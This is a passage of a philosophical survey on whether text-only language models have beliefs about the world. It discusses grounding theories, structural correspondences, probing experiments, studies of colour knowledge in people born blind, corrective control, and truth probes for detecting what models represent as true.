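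A text-only model could meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. They have seen, handled and argued about the things they describe, so what they write depends on what those things are like. People rely on others in a similar way when they read about quarks or ancient cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model depends entirely on people's contact with the world, which makes it substantially different from animals.

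Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees an obstacle in the fact that people often use a word when its referent is nowhere near, because they write about absent, past, possible and fictional things. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But a belief that Paris is the capital of France requires information about what Paris is like, not a signal that Paris is nearby. Text carries plenty of that information. If Lyon had been the capital for the last two centuries, encyclopedias would have listed Lyon as the capital.

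For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows text prediction. Suppose one internal state makes a model more likely to answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, and another makes it more likely to answer "Sydney". Human raters who know the answer reward "Canberra", so training strengthens the first state and weakens the second. On this account, the first state survives because it carries correct information about Australia, so carrying that information becomes its function.

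They suggest more tentatively that predicting text could sometimes be enough to give a model internal states that are about things, most plausibly in a domain with strict rules. A network that has to predict legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board, so training may select states that track it. Their conditions don't mention senses or a body, and adding a camera wouldn't help unless training had selected the model's states for tracking what the camera shows.

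None of this is meant to show that models understand anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* leaves that question aside, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would answer the grounding argument against belief, which assumes that only perception or action can link a state to a thing. If indirect information and selection are enough to link a model's states to things without the model itself perceiving or acting, that assumption is false and the argument fails. The model might still lack beliefs, because it might not take anything to be true.

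Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states could have content that doesn't match any human concept, because training rewards different things than human life does. A state that helps a model answer questions about capitals might track a mixture of political status and prominence in the news. That state would be about the world, but it wouldn't quite be a person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

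### Contact at second hand

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that training selects a model's states but asks what it selects them for. (He wrote the reply in 2026, though the journal issue is dated 2023.) An animal's states are selected for helping the animal itself, as a frog's detector helps it eat, and the animal goes hungry when they are wrong. A model's states are selected for helping it produce text that people approve of. Raters do care whether an answer is true, but they judge a piece of text, and the model receives only a score, so its contact with the world comes through the raters.

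Cojocariu also thinks the first condition applies the idea of information too broadly. The frog's detector stops responding when the fly goes away. No fire controls a model's state for fire in this way, although fires are among the distant causes of the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can also acquire temporary functions while it processes a prompt, with no change to its weights. Cojocariu thinks these functions are even more clearly a matter of language alone.

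Two of his examples are less convincing than this argument. He says that a photograph of a cat doesn't refer to the cat, even though it preserves the scene faithfully and has the right causal history. But most people would say that the photograph is of that cat, which is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière want to say about a model's states. He also says that a model is even further from referring to anything, like an AI-generated picture for which no cat posed. But the texts that shaped a model's state for Paris came from people's dealings with one particular city, whereas a generated picture needn't come from any particular cat.

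In the other example, settlers take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum, and "heavy" changes its associations because gravity is 0.38 times that on Earth. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that its states track text about a world, not the world itself. But the advice is bad on Mars because it fits Earth, and a map of Earth is still about Earth when someone uses it on Mars. A settler who grew up on Earth and hadn't been told about the conditions on Mars might give the same advice. The example does show that the model's information is old and second-hand.

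Cojocariu's more basic claim is that people learn in an order that can't be reversed. A child meets dogs, then attaches the word "dog" to those encounters, and only later uses it in general statements such as "dogs are mammals". He concludes that a model that starts with general statements can never think about dogs. This would explain why the distant reader, who has seen other cities, can think about Paris but a model can't.

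However, he also holds that no test carried out in language can tell real grounding from sufficient mastery of language. If he is right, nothing a text-only model writes could count for or against his view, which depends entirely on his theory of how human words become connected to the world.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to conclusions about the world. On one route she consults what people have written and interprets it. On the other she prompts a model and interprets its output. For a question asked in situation h, the model's answer is sound if

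P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here P_AI(h) is the set of propositions a reader takes from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set an ideally informed person could draw from reliable human writing. A model hallucinates when its answer adds a proposition that isn't in the second set. The diagram also has an arrow for experience, which connects people directly to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, so Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model's successes depend on connections human authors had already made.

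The mathematics doesn't establish this conclusion, because the paper's diagram already leaves experience out of the model's route. The paper also allows that a human author can be connected to Paris through reliable documents alone, so it needs to explain why the same documents can't connect a model to Paris. Its answer is that human readers have bodies and belong to a community in which others can ask them to justify what they say. That may matter for whether a reader knows something about Paris, but it is less clear why it should determine which city her thought is about.

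Floridi and colleagues reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if some of a model's states track things in the world, the tracking depends on humans' contact with those things, and "inheritance is not possession". Coelho Mollo and Millière also trace the link through human contact with the world, so the two sides disagree about whether a state can be about something purely at second hand. People can think about Cicero after only reading about him, but Floridi and colleagues could reply that these readers have met other people. That would again raise the question of how many direct links a believer needs.

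Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, suspects that much of this debate relies on too simple a picture of reference, in which one word hooks onto one thing. He proposes that reference has a profile, which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and habits of correction. People judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject, since they can't inspect a hook in her head. A model lacks the memories, perceptions and feelings, but Rhee thinks it may inherit other parts of the profile from language and store them as numbers spread across the network. He calls this a derivative form of reference and denies that models refer as people do.

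If Rhee is right, asking which parts of the profile a model has, and where they came from, is more informative than asking whether the model is grounded. But a profile can't by itself determine what a belief is about. The two models in the Twin Earth example, trained on matching texts about different liquids, would have the same profile for "water". Their states differ because the texts have different histories, and Rhee accepts that causal history matters too.

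### Relations that mirror relations

Another reply to the octopus appeals to structure instead of signals. A structural correspondence exists when relations among internal states mirror relations among things. More exactly, there is a way f of pairing internal states with things so that, for a relation R among the states and a relation S among the things,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

The two relations needn't be of the same kind. Williams gives the example of "place cells" in a rat's brain, each most active when the rat is in a certain place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. According to several models of route planning, rats use these connections to find a short way to a goal.

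Researchers look for similar patterns in language models by treating the activations in a layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The points for "country", "town" and "city" lie close together, some way from the cluster for "income", "payment" and "costs". Directions in the space can also correspond to relations. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found in an early language model that

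king − man + woman ≈ queen

In 2021 Abdou and colleagues studied three language models trained only on text, including BERT. They compared the models' internal representations of colour words with a standard system for describing how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to have similar representations, and the overall match was modest but statistically significant.

Anders Søgaard used correspondences of this kind in 2023 to answer Bender and Koller. He starts from the finding that word spaces built separately from different languages have similar shapes, presumably because their speakers live in much the same world. Researchers can often rotate one space onto the other and read off translations with little or no help from a dictionary. The spaces that computer-vision systems build from images are also partly similar in shape to word spaces, so fitting the two shapes together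 could be enough to match the point for "coconut" with the region for pictures of coconuts. Søgaard concludes that what words refer to can probably be learned from text alone.

The argument undermines the claim that text contains no trace of what words refer to. But structure by itself may not pick out one set of things. Someone with a list of the distances between twenty unnamed towns could draw a map from it, but she couldn't tell whether she had drawn the right map or its mirror image. Richer structure leaves fewer alternatives, and Søgaard could say that language is very rich. Even if that richness leaves only one, a text-only model has no space of images, so a researcher who lines up the two spaces is adding something the model lacks. Her success shows that the model's states could help her work out what "coconut" refers to, but not that those states were about coconuts before she began.

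### Boards, maps and family trees

The best-known early experiment on structure in such networks used the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, built like a language model, only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each move was a token naming a square. After training on 20 million computer-generated games, the network proposed an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% for probes on an untrained network.

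They also changed the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so its predictions depended on these states. Coelho Mollo and Millière think results like this support the idea that training a model to predict can favor internal states that track what produced the data.

Othello is an unusually favourable case, though, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. The computer-generated games also had no physical board. The experiment shows that a network can work out a structure that its input only implies, beyond storing which moves often follow others. By contrast, the word "Paris" doesn't imply where the city is, so a model has to learn its location from what people wrote.

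Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for knowledge of this second kind in 2023. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained simple probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. In the largest model, the probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places they hadn't been trained on. Other probes predicted the dates of historical figures and works of art nearly as well. Williams describes directions in the activation space along which an event fell between the events before and after it.

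Unlike Othello boards, these maps concern things outside the input. But the researchers trained the probes on the true coordinates, and a probe can find a pattern that the model never uses. Nearby places also tend to appear in the same texts, so a record of which names occur together could produce the map as a by-product.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tests how models use relations, using 11 open-weight models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. The models were given short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about a relation that the prompt only implied, such as the one between Alice and Carol. The study covered 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions, with 50 trials for each condition. Models above roughly ten billion parameters usually answered correctly,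 even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

To see how the models stored the relations, Qin and colleagues swapped parts of the activations from one prompt into another. They recorded a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona", and put the activations for "Eve" in place of those for the first "Beth". If the model had attached "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it should now have called Daisy her mother. Instead it treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter. Eve had taken over Beth's place in the first family. The activations for a name n in a role s were roughly the sum of one part for the name and one for the role:

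a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

Here φ_name(n) is the part that depends on the name and φ_role(s) is the part that depends on the role. The researchers could swap two people's roles by adding and subtracting the difference between the role parts.

Another swap tested whether the models build a single map that gives everyone a position, or store the stated relations as separate links and combine them when answering a question. The results mostly favoured separate links, with some exceptions, especially in family trees. The researchers could also edit one link so that a model named Daisy as Beth's mother but still called Beth the daughter of Alice.

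These results partly answer the objection that mere associations can't represent who did what to whom. The larger models seem to have a place for each role and to put names in those places. But the experiment has little to do with what the names stand for. The models did just as well with random strings, which stood for nobody, and all the relations came from the prompt. So a model can have the structure that a belief about a family would need without having a belief about any family. The study doesn't show whether facts learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, have the same structure.

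### A match that the model uses

Williams argues that a correspondence can't make a state about something unless the system exploits it. Correspondences are easy to find, and some arise by chance. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's states still wouldn't be about asteroids. He says exploitation requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal relation and that its success depend on how well that relation matches the one outside.

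A 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick bears on the first requirement. They gave language models a prompt that stated the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", its answer tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the list of likely answers. Still, the result suggests that the models use a relation between their states for countries and their states for capitals.

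That relation inside the model could mirror either the political relation between countries and their capitals or a pattern in text, such as how often "Warsaw" follows "the capital of Poland is". The two usually agree, because people mostly write the truth about capitals. Which match matters depends on what counts as success for the model.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. He thinks training history determines the task, as natural selection determines that a frog's task is to catch flies and not just small dark things. This leads him to the distinction Hofweber and colleagues drew between base models, whose task is prediction, and models later trained to be truthful.

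A base model might still use the facts to predict text. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then depart from them. It might equally go straight from one set of word statistics to another. Williams proposes an experiment to find out, using countries whose names may occur more often with another city than with the capital. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers would adjust a layer's activations to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics. They would see which change improved a base model's predictions more, or, in a model later trained to be truthful, which change led to more true answers.

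The closest experiment Williams discusses is by Chen and colleagues (2023). They used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped a little. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the encoded location changed the models' answers. But as Williams points out, both models were trained only to predict text, so by his standard Chen and colleagues should have measured prediction, not truth. They also didn't test whether changing how well the activations matched word statistics would have mattered as much.

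So text tasks could show that a model uses a match between its states and the world, provided its training made success on those tasks depend on the world. For models trained on human ratings, Williams's comparison leaves out the gap that Hofweber and colleagues acknowledged between what is true and what raters believe. If the raters haven't heard about Kraków either, the model's states might match the raters' beliefs rather than the facts or the statistics of text. Cojocariu's objection is strong here, since only an actual fly feeds a frog. Researchers would need to add popular misconceptions to the experiment and use models whose training rewarded the correct answer even when most people would have got it wrong.

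## What perception adds to beliefs learned from words

Even if training gives a text-only model internal states about Paris, the model has never seen the city. People who know a place only from books often feel that they are missing something too. It is easier to say what they are missing with a smaller object. Suppose a woman looks at a cup on her kitchen table. Looking gives her four things that reading about cups would not:

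- **A link to a particular object.** She can think "that cup is cracked", even if the cup belongs to a set of six and she couldn't describe it well enough to single it out.
- **News of the present.** She learns that the cup is on the table now. If she looks out of the window, she also learns that it is raining.
- **Correction.** If she thought the cup was clean, the tea stain shows her that she was wrong, even if nobody else has noticed it.
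- **Knowledge of how things look and feel.** She knows how this shade of green looks and how the crack feels under her thumb.

### Words as a substitute

When the woman phones a friend and tells him about the cup, he can believe that it is cracked, because his information comes from that cup through her. A user who types the same thing to a model may give it a similar link to the cup. Jessica Pepp suggested in 2025 that models come into contact with whatever shaped their users' messages. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, replies that someone else did the perceiving, and that nothing in the exchange reveals when the user was wrong. The friend is in the same position, since he wouldn't know if the woman put the cup down and picked up another from the set. He can have beliefs about objects that people tell him about, but he can't pick out new objects or keep track of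 old ones himself.

Text can also provide current information if it arrives soon enough. For an hour or so, a message saying that it is raining in Paris is as good as seeing the rain. A model can learn from its training text that Paris is often wet in November, but not that it is raining there now, so it has no basis for a belief about today's weather unless the news is in its prompt. Its belief that Paris is the capital of France stays reliable for much longer because countries rarely change their capitals.

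Other people's words can also correct mistakes. Someone who thinks Lyon is the capital of France will soon read otherwise. But this happens only if somebody notices the mistake and mentions it. As Reynolds says of the octopus on its cable, "What isn't on the wire can't correct what is." A mistaken belief that is never corrected is still a belief, though, so at first sight the lack of correction makes beliefs less reliable without preventing them.

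Words are worst at conveying how things look and feel. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. Many people think she would still learn what red looks like when she first saw a ripe tomato. If they are right, she could already believe in her room that tomatoes are red, but she would have to see the colour before she could believe that tomatoes look like *that*.

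### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind man might learn that marigolds are yellow but take "yellow" to mean their texture. If having a belief about something required perceiving it, people born blind would have no beliefs about colour.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments. In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 kinds of object and judged whether two objects of the same kind would share a colour. In the second, they imagined an island with unfamiliar objects, such as green "Enly" gems that supplied power, and guessed whether another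 object of the same kind would be the same colour. In the third, they explained why things have the colours they do.

Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But the two groups agreed closely about how colour works. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgements about the objects on the island, which nobody had ever seen. About half of each group explained the colours of things like stop signs by convention, and about a quarter by the need to make them visible. Someone making Locke's mistake wouldn't be expected to mention visibility, since a texture doesn't make a sign easier to see from a distance. Even a blind four-year-old called Kelli, in a 1985 study, knew that only the eyes can perceive colour.

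In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) studied where such knowledge comes from by asking 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people about the size, height, shape, skin texture and colour of animals. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles of similar animals. The correlation between blind and sighted participants' sortings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, but blind participants did not.

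The low figure for colour is surprising because sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by memorising descriptions, they should have known most about colour. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They can infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, but they can't infer colours this way, such as the pink of a flamingo.

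Learning from words without perception can also lead to confident mistakes. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who thought polar bears were black and gave a coherent reason for thinking so. Seeing a polar bear would have corrected the mistake. Still, the mistake was about the colour of polar bears, so the participant had a belief about their colour.

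Blind people use some of these beliefs less than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) cites an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. That makes sense, because colour doesn't help a blind person find a banana. But if believing something involves relying on it, a blind person has fewer occasions to show that she believes bananas are yellow.

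Blind people also lack beliefs about the colours of most things around them. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of someone blind from birth trying to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. He may know that red is closer to orange than to green, but he can't tell whether this shirt is red. He can identify the shirt by touch and has learned about red from words, but he can't connect the two until a sighted person tells him the shirt's colour.

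### The same questions for a text-only model

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Having many colours served the purpose of only one object in each pair.

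All the groups gave more colours to things in which colour served a purpose. On average, a sighted participant's answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind participant's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants. The researchers then looked only at differences within pairs, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book had than the manual. On this measure, GPT-4's answers correlated with the blind group's (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group's (0.23).

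When the researchers asked for reasons, sighted people often mentioned things they owned. Blind people talked about what the maker was trying to do, such as using colours to grab a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals by what was usual in "most I've seen". It had never seen a manual, so it presumably picked up the phrase from people who had. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about makers' purposes as people do or imitates the results of such reasoning by drawing on an enormous memory.

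The model does better than many blind people on arbitrary facts, such as aardvarks being brown and axolotls being pink. But the quantity of text seems to matter. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes gave colours like green for bananas, apparently because people mention unusual colours more often than obvious ones. A child who has seen bananas doesn't have to rely on what people mention.

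### The distant past

Sighted people also have many beliefs about things they have never perceived. Nobody alive has seen Julius Caesar, but most people who have heard of him believe that he was murdered. They rely on what philosophers call testimony, which means learning from what other people say or write. A historian can examine a coin with Caesar's head on it, but she is seeing a coin, not Caesar. Perception gives nobody a direct link to him or any news of him, and nobody knows how his voice sounded. People are slow to correct mistaken beliefs about him because they need new documents, new finds or better arguments about the old ones. A theory that requires people to perceive whatever they have beliefs about would imply that nobody believes anything about Caesar.

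A text-only model gets its information about Caesar from many of the same books as people do, but it doesn't take part in testimony as they do. Reynolds notes that testimony normally involves a speaker who takes responsibility for what she asserts and a hearer who trusts her. He also expects a text-only model to keep general patterns better than details such as exact quotations, catalogue numbers and lists of authors. For example, it might describe Caesar's murder accurately but cite a book that doesn't exist.

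Losing track of a belief's source makes the belief harder to check but doesn't remove it. Most people who believe that Caesar was murdered couldn't say where they learned it. A deeper problem comes from David Hume, who thought that people are justified in trusting testimony only because they have found by experience that it usually fits the facts. A text-only model can compare texts with each other but not with the things they describe. If Hume was right, it may have no good reason to trust anything it reads. Its beliefs would then be unjustified, but it could still have them, just as people often hold unjustified beliefs.

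### Other senses and a body

People who learn about something from words have often perceived some of the things those words describe. A reader of Roman history has seen men, knives and blood, and someone born blind has held bananas and felt the heat of a fire. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people born blind share sighted people's association of red with heat. They may have learned this association from words, but they have felt heat themselves. A text-only model has learned both "red" and "hot" only from text.

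Some evidence suggests that blind people's other senses shape their understanding of visual words. Speed and colleagues asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from an early age, and 17 sighted ones, to rate how strongly they associated words with six senses, including touch and the sense of one's own body. They found signs that touch makes up for some of what sight would have contributed. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) cites a brain study in which blind adults responded differently to "rainbow", which they can't perceive, than to "rain", which they can, or to "freedom", which nobody can. So blind people don't seem to treat "rainbow" the way they treat abstract words.

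Other evidence gives language a larger role. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, parts of the brain that process vision represent how similar colours are in sighted people, while regions connected with language do so in people born blind. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. They could hardly have learned this by handling red and yellow things, because they couldn't see the colours.

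These studies count strongly against the claim that a belief about something requires perception of that thing. They don't refute the weaker claim that a believer must have perceived something, because every person who has learned a language has had at least one sense. GPT-4's answers about colour are some evidence that touch and hearing aren't needed to get such questions right. A defender of the weaker claim can reply that the answers only show what a model can produce, not what it believes. She would then need to explain why a belief about the capital of France should depend on having perceived something unrelated, such as the heat of a fire.

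### Shanahan's pot

One possible explanation, from Murray Shanahan, is that believers can check their beliefs against the world. In an earlier paper he argued that having beliefs about the world we share requires a general ability to revise them in light of evidence from that world. He thought a bare model lacked this ability because it had nothing outside itself to check its words against, and that a simple chat assistant lacked it too because it could only exchange text with a user.

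In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that he is interested in how people should use words, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and makes no claim about what models ultimately are. When he writes that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. Some readers took him to mean that a language model merely predicts tokens and therefore can't have beliefs, a reading he rejects.

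Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like one in which someone wants to know whether a pot is full of water. Another person looks in and reports back, and both adjust what they say and do. A simple chat assistant can't go and check the pot. Shanahan is happy for people to say loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" something, because it helps them follow the conversation, but he wouldn't say it has beliefs in the full sense. He becomes less cautious about using the word as developers add images, then tools such as web search and code, and finally a real or simulated body.

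Shanahan's condition concerns a general ability to check beliefs, so people can meet it even if they can't check every belief they hold. A woman in Canada can't look into a pot in Paris, and a historian can't observe Caesar, but both have the general ability. It is less clear why a belief should require having this ability now rather than having used it in the past. If an accident left the historian unable to see, hear, feel or move, she would surely still believe that Caesar was murdered. Shanahan could say that the word "believe" still applies because of her earlier life, but then the ability to check isn't itself a requirement. A chat assistant can also change its answer about the pot if the user goes and looks, although it has to take the user's word for what was inside.

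### Corrective control

Reynolds makes this idea of checking more precise, and separates it from the question of what a model's states are about. He considers what he calls an arrangement: a model together with whatever prompts, records, tools, sensors and human reviewers are active for a given task. An output is "answerable" to its subject if a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces or accepts, even much later. An arrangement has "corrective control" only if it has live routes by which it can detect a new mismatch and repair it. Suppose an assistant with a camera says that a pot is full. For corrective control, the arrangement needs five features:

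1. **Target access.** The state of the pot makes a difference to what reaches the arrangement. A camera that points at the wall is no use.
2. **Detectability.** The arrangement can register that its claim doesn't fit what the camera shows.
3. **An independent check.** The check doesn't simply repeat the original error, as it might if the same faulty image recognition did both jobs.
4. **Attribution.** The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
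5. **Effective uptake.** The arrangement can improve its answer in time.

All five features have to lie on one connected path. In Reynolds's example, a thermometer has a monitor that correctly warns when its readings drift, but everyone ignores the warnings. The first four features are present but the fifth is missing, so there is no corrective control.

A text-only model benefits from corrections that people made before its training ended. For example, geographers fixed errors in their maps, which improved the model's answers. Reynolds calls this "derivative answerability". The benefit depends on what people were aiming for when they made the corrections, since a model trained on propaganda inherits the results of efforts to persuade. Once training has stopped, new facts about the world can't reach the model this way. An automatic checker detects errors and changes the weights during training,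 but the finished model no longer has the checker. If a user corrects the model during a conversation, the correction lasts only as long as the conversation, unless other software saves it.

Reynolds concludes that a belief can be about the world without corrective control. He predicts that text-only systems will do well where plentiful, stable text is a good guide to the facts, and badly on recent events, obscure sources, local observations and new measurements. A person who has only words to go on gets roughly the same things wrong.

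He doesn't offer a theory of belief, and corrective control would be an odd requirement for belief because it varies from subject to subject. A person has it for the pot in front of her and hardly at all for Caesar, yet she has beliefs about both. Shanahan's condition suggests that some general amount of it is necessary, but nobody has said how much.

### Images, code and robots

Most leading models now draw on more than text. The table shows what each additional source of information can contribute if the system uses it well.

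| The model has | Particular objects | The present | Correction | Looks and feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only text | Those people mention | Only what the prompt reports | Only from users, and briefly | Descriptions and comparisons |
| Web search | Those on the pages it finds | As recent as the pages | From other people's records | Descriptions and comparisons |
| Images | Those in the picture | Only if the picture is live | Possible, if something compares claim and picture | Information about colour and shape |
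| Code it can run | Programs and files | The result of the latest run | Strong, for programs | None |
| A robot body | Those it can see, follow and handle | Yes | Strong, if failures affect what it does next | Also information from touch, if it has the sensors |

A photograph of the cracked cup shows the model that particular cup, so the user doesn't have to describe it. But the model may respond to the wrong thing in the picture. Shanahan noted that a model might say "dog" because it was shown a kennel, and Reynolds points to systems that describe objects that aren't in the image. Reynolds expects image input to help with recognising objects but not with exact measurement, and he notes that it doesn't by itself supply a check. Whether images also give a model the experience that Mary lacked is a question about consciousness. A model doesn't need that experience to believe that tomatoes are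 red, just as Mary didn't.

Running code is the clearest case of correction. The model writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and changes the function. The message is text, but it isn't testimony, because the program produced it without a person having to look at the program first. A model that takes only text as input can therefore learn about a particular program or file from the thing itself. It could learn about temperature in the same way from a thermometer that printed its readings, though it would then have a sensor. What the senses provide seems to depend less on the form of the input than on what produced it. Running code still has limits as a check, since a badly written test can pass when the program doesn't work, and running code can't tell a model whether it is raining in Paris.

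Reynolds proposes an experiment to test whether such additions help only with the kinds of questions they should. Researchers would give a medical system either access to records or a measuring tool. Records should help with questions that published guidelines answer, and the tool with questions about a particular patient's condition. If records helped equally with both, that would count against his distinctions. He admits that a simpler theory, that systems do better with more relevant information, predicts the same result. He therefore also calls for harder tests on new combinations of tools and tasks. No one has yet tested his predictions.

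A robot could look in Shanahan's pot, and if it dropped the pot, the broken pieces would give it quick and specific feedback. But having a body doesn't automatically change what the language model inside the robot represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a model that only translates spoken orders into commands, while a separate system moves the robot. They think this model gains no new ability to refer to things, because its states haven't been selected for success in dealing with those things. They see more promise in "vision language action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these on images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements, so training can favour states that help the robot act successfully.

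Such a robot might still learn about Paris only from words. If it has only ever worked in one kitchen, it is like the distant reader, who has seen other cities. Its direct links to things in the kitchen could help it understand words like "full", "near" and perhaps "building". But these links could help with its beliefs about Paris only if it used the same internal states in the kitchen as when it read about France.

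## Telling belief from linguistic competence inside the model

A model that answers "Paris" because it believes Paris is the capital of France gives the same answer as a model that is only good at continuing text. According to the competence argument, the answer is therefore not evidence of belief. But the two models would differ internally, and many researchers have looked inside models for a state that marks sentences as true.

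### How to build a truth probe

A truth probe reads a model's activations and gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for "true". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect sentences whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label them.
2. Feed each sentence to the language model and record the activations for its last word in one of the later layers.
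3. Train the probe to match the activations to the labels. The probe never receives the sentences themselves.
4. Test it on sentences about a topic that was missing from its training.

The last word matters because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones. In "The earth is round", only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. Testing the probe on a new topic helps rule out the possibility that it has only learned something about cities.

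In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell followed this procedure with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 6,084 sentences on six topics. They trained their probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with Meta's larger LLaMA 30b. Their probes correctly classified 81–83% of sentences about scientific facts and 72–77% of sentences about companies.

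### Two early methods and the word "not"

Hardly any of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some that did, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new sentences were true, so random guessing would score about 50%. The probes scored 37–41% on the negated sentences about scientific facts and 43–56% on those about companies.

Most of these scores are worse than guessing, which suggests that the probes had learned something systematic but wrong. They may have responded to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, and hardly at all to "doesn't". Words that belong together usually make a positive sentence true and a negated one false. If so, the probes had found a skill with words, which is all a model has according to the competence argument.

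To make the task easier, Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the positive version of every test sentence and on negated sentences about the other topic. Accuracy rose only to 53–60% for facts and 57–63% for companies. LLaMA 30b itself may have handled negation badly, in which case no probe could have done well.

Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search uses pairs made up of a sentence, x⁺, and its negation, x⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this penalty as small as possible:

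(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Here p(x) is the probe's output for x. The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as coherent credences in a proposition and its negation do. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every sentence. The formula does not depend on which sentence is true.

Burns and colleagues reported that their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and were slightly more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked whether a statement was true. If that holds up, a model can represent a sentence as true while writing that it is false, and it would be hard to explain the difference by skill at writing.

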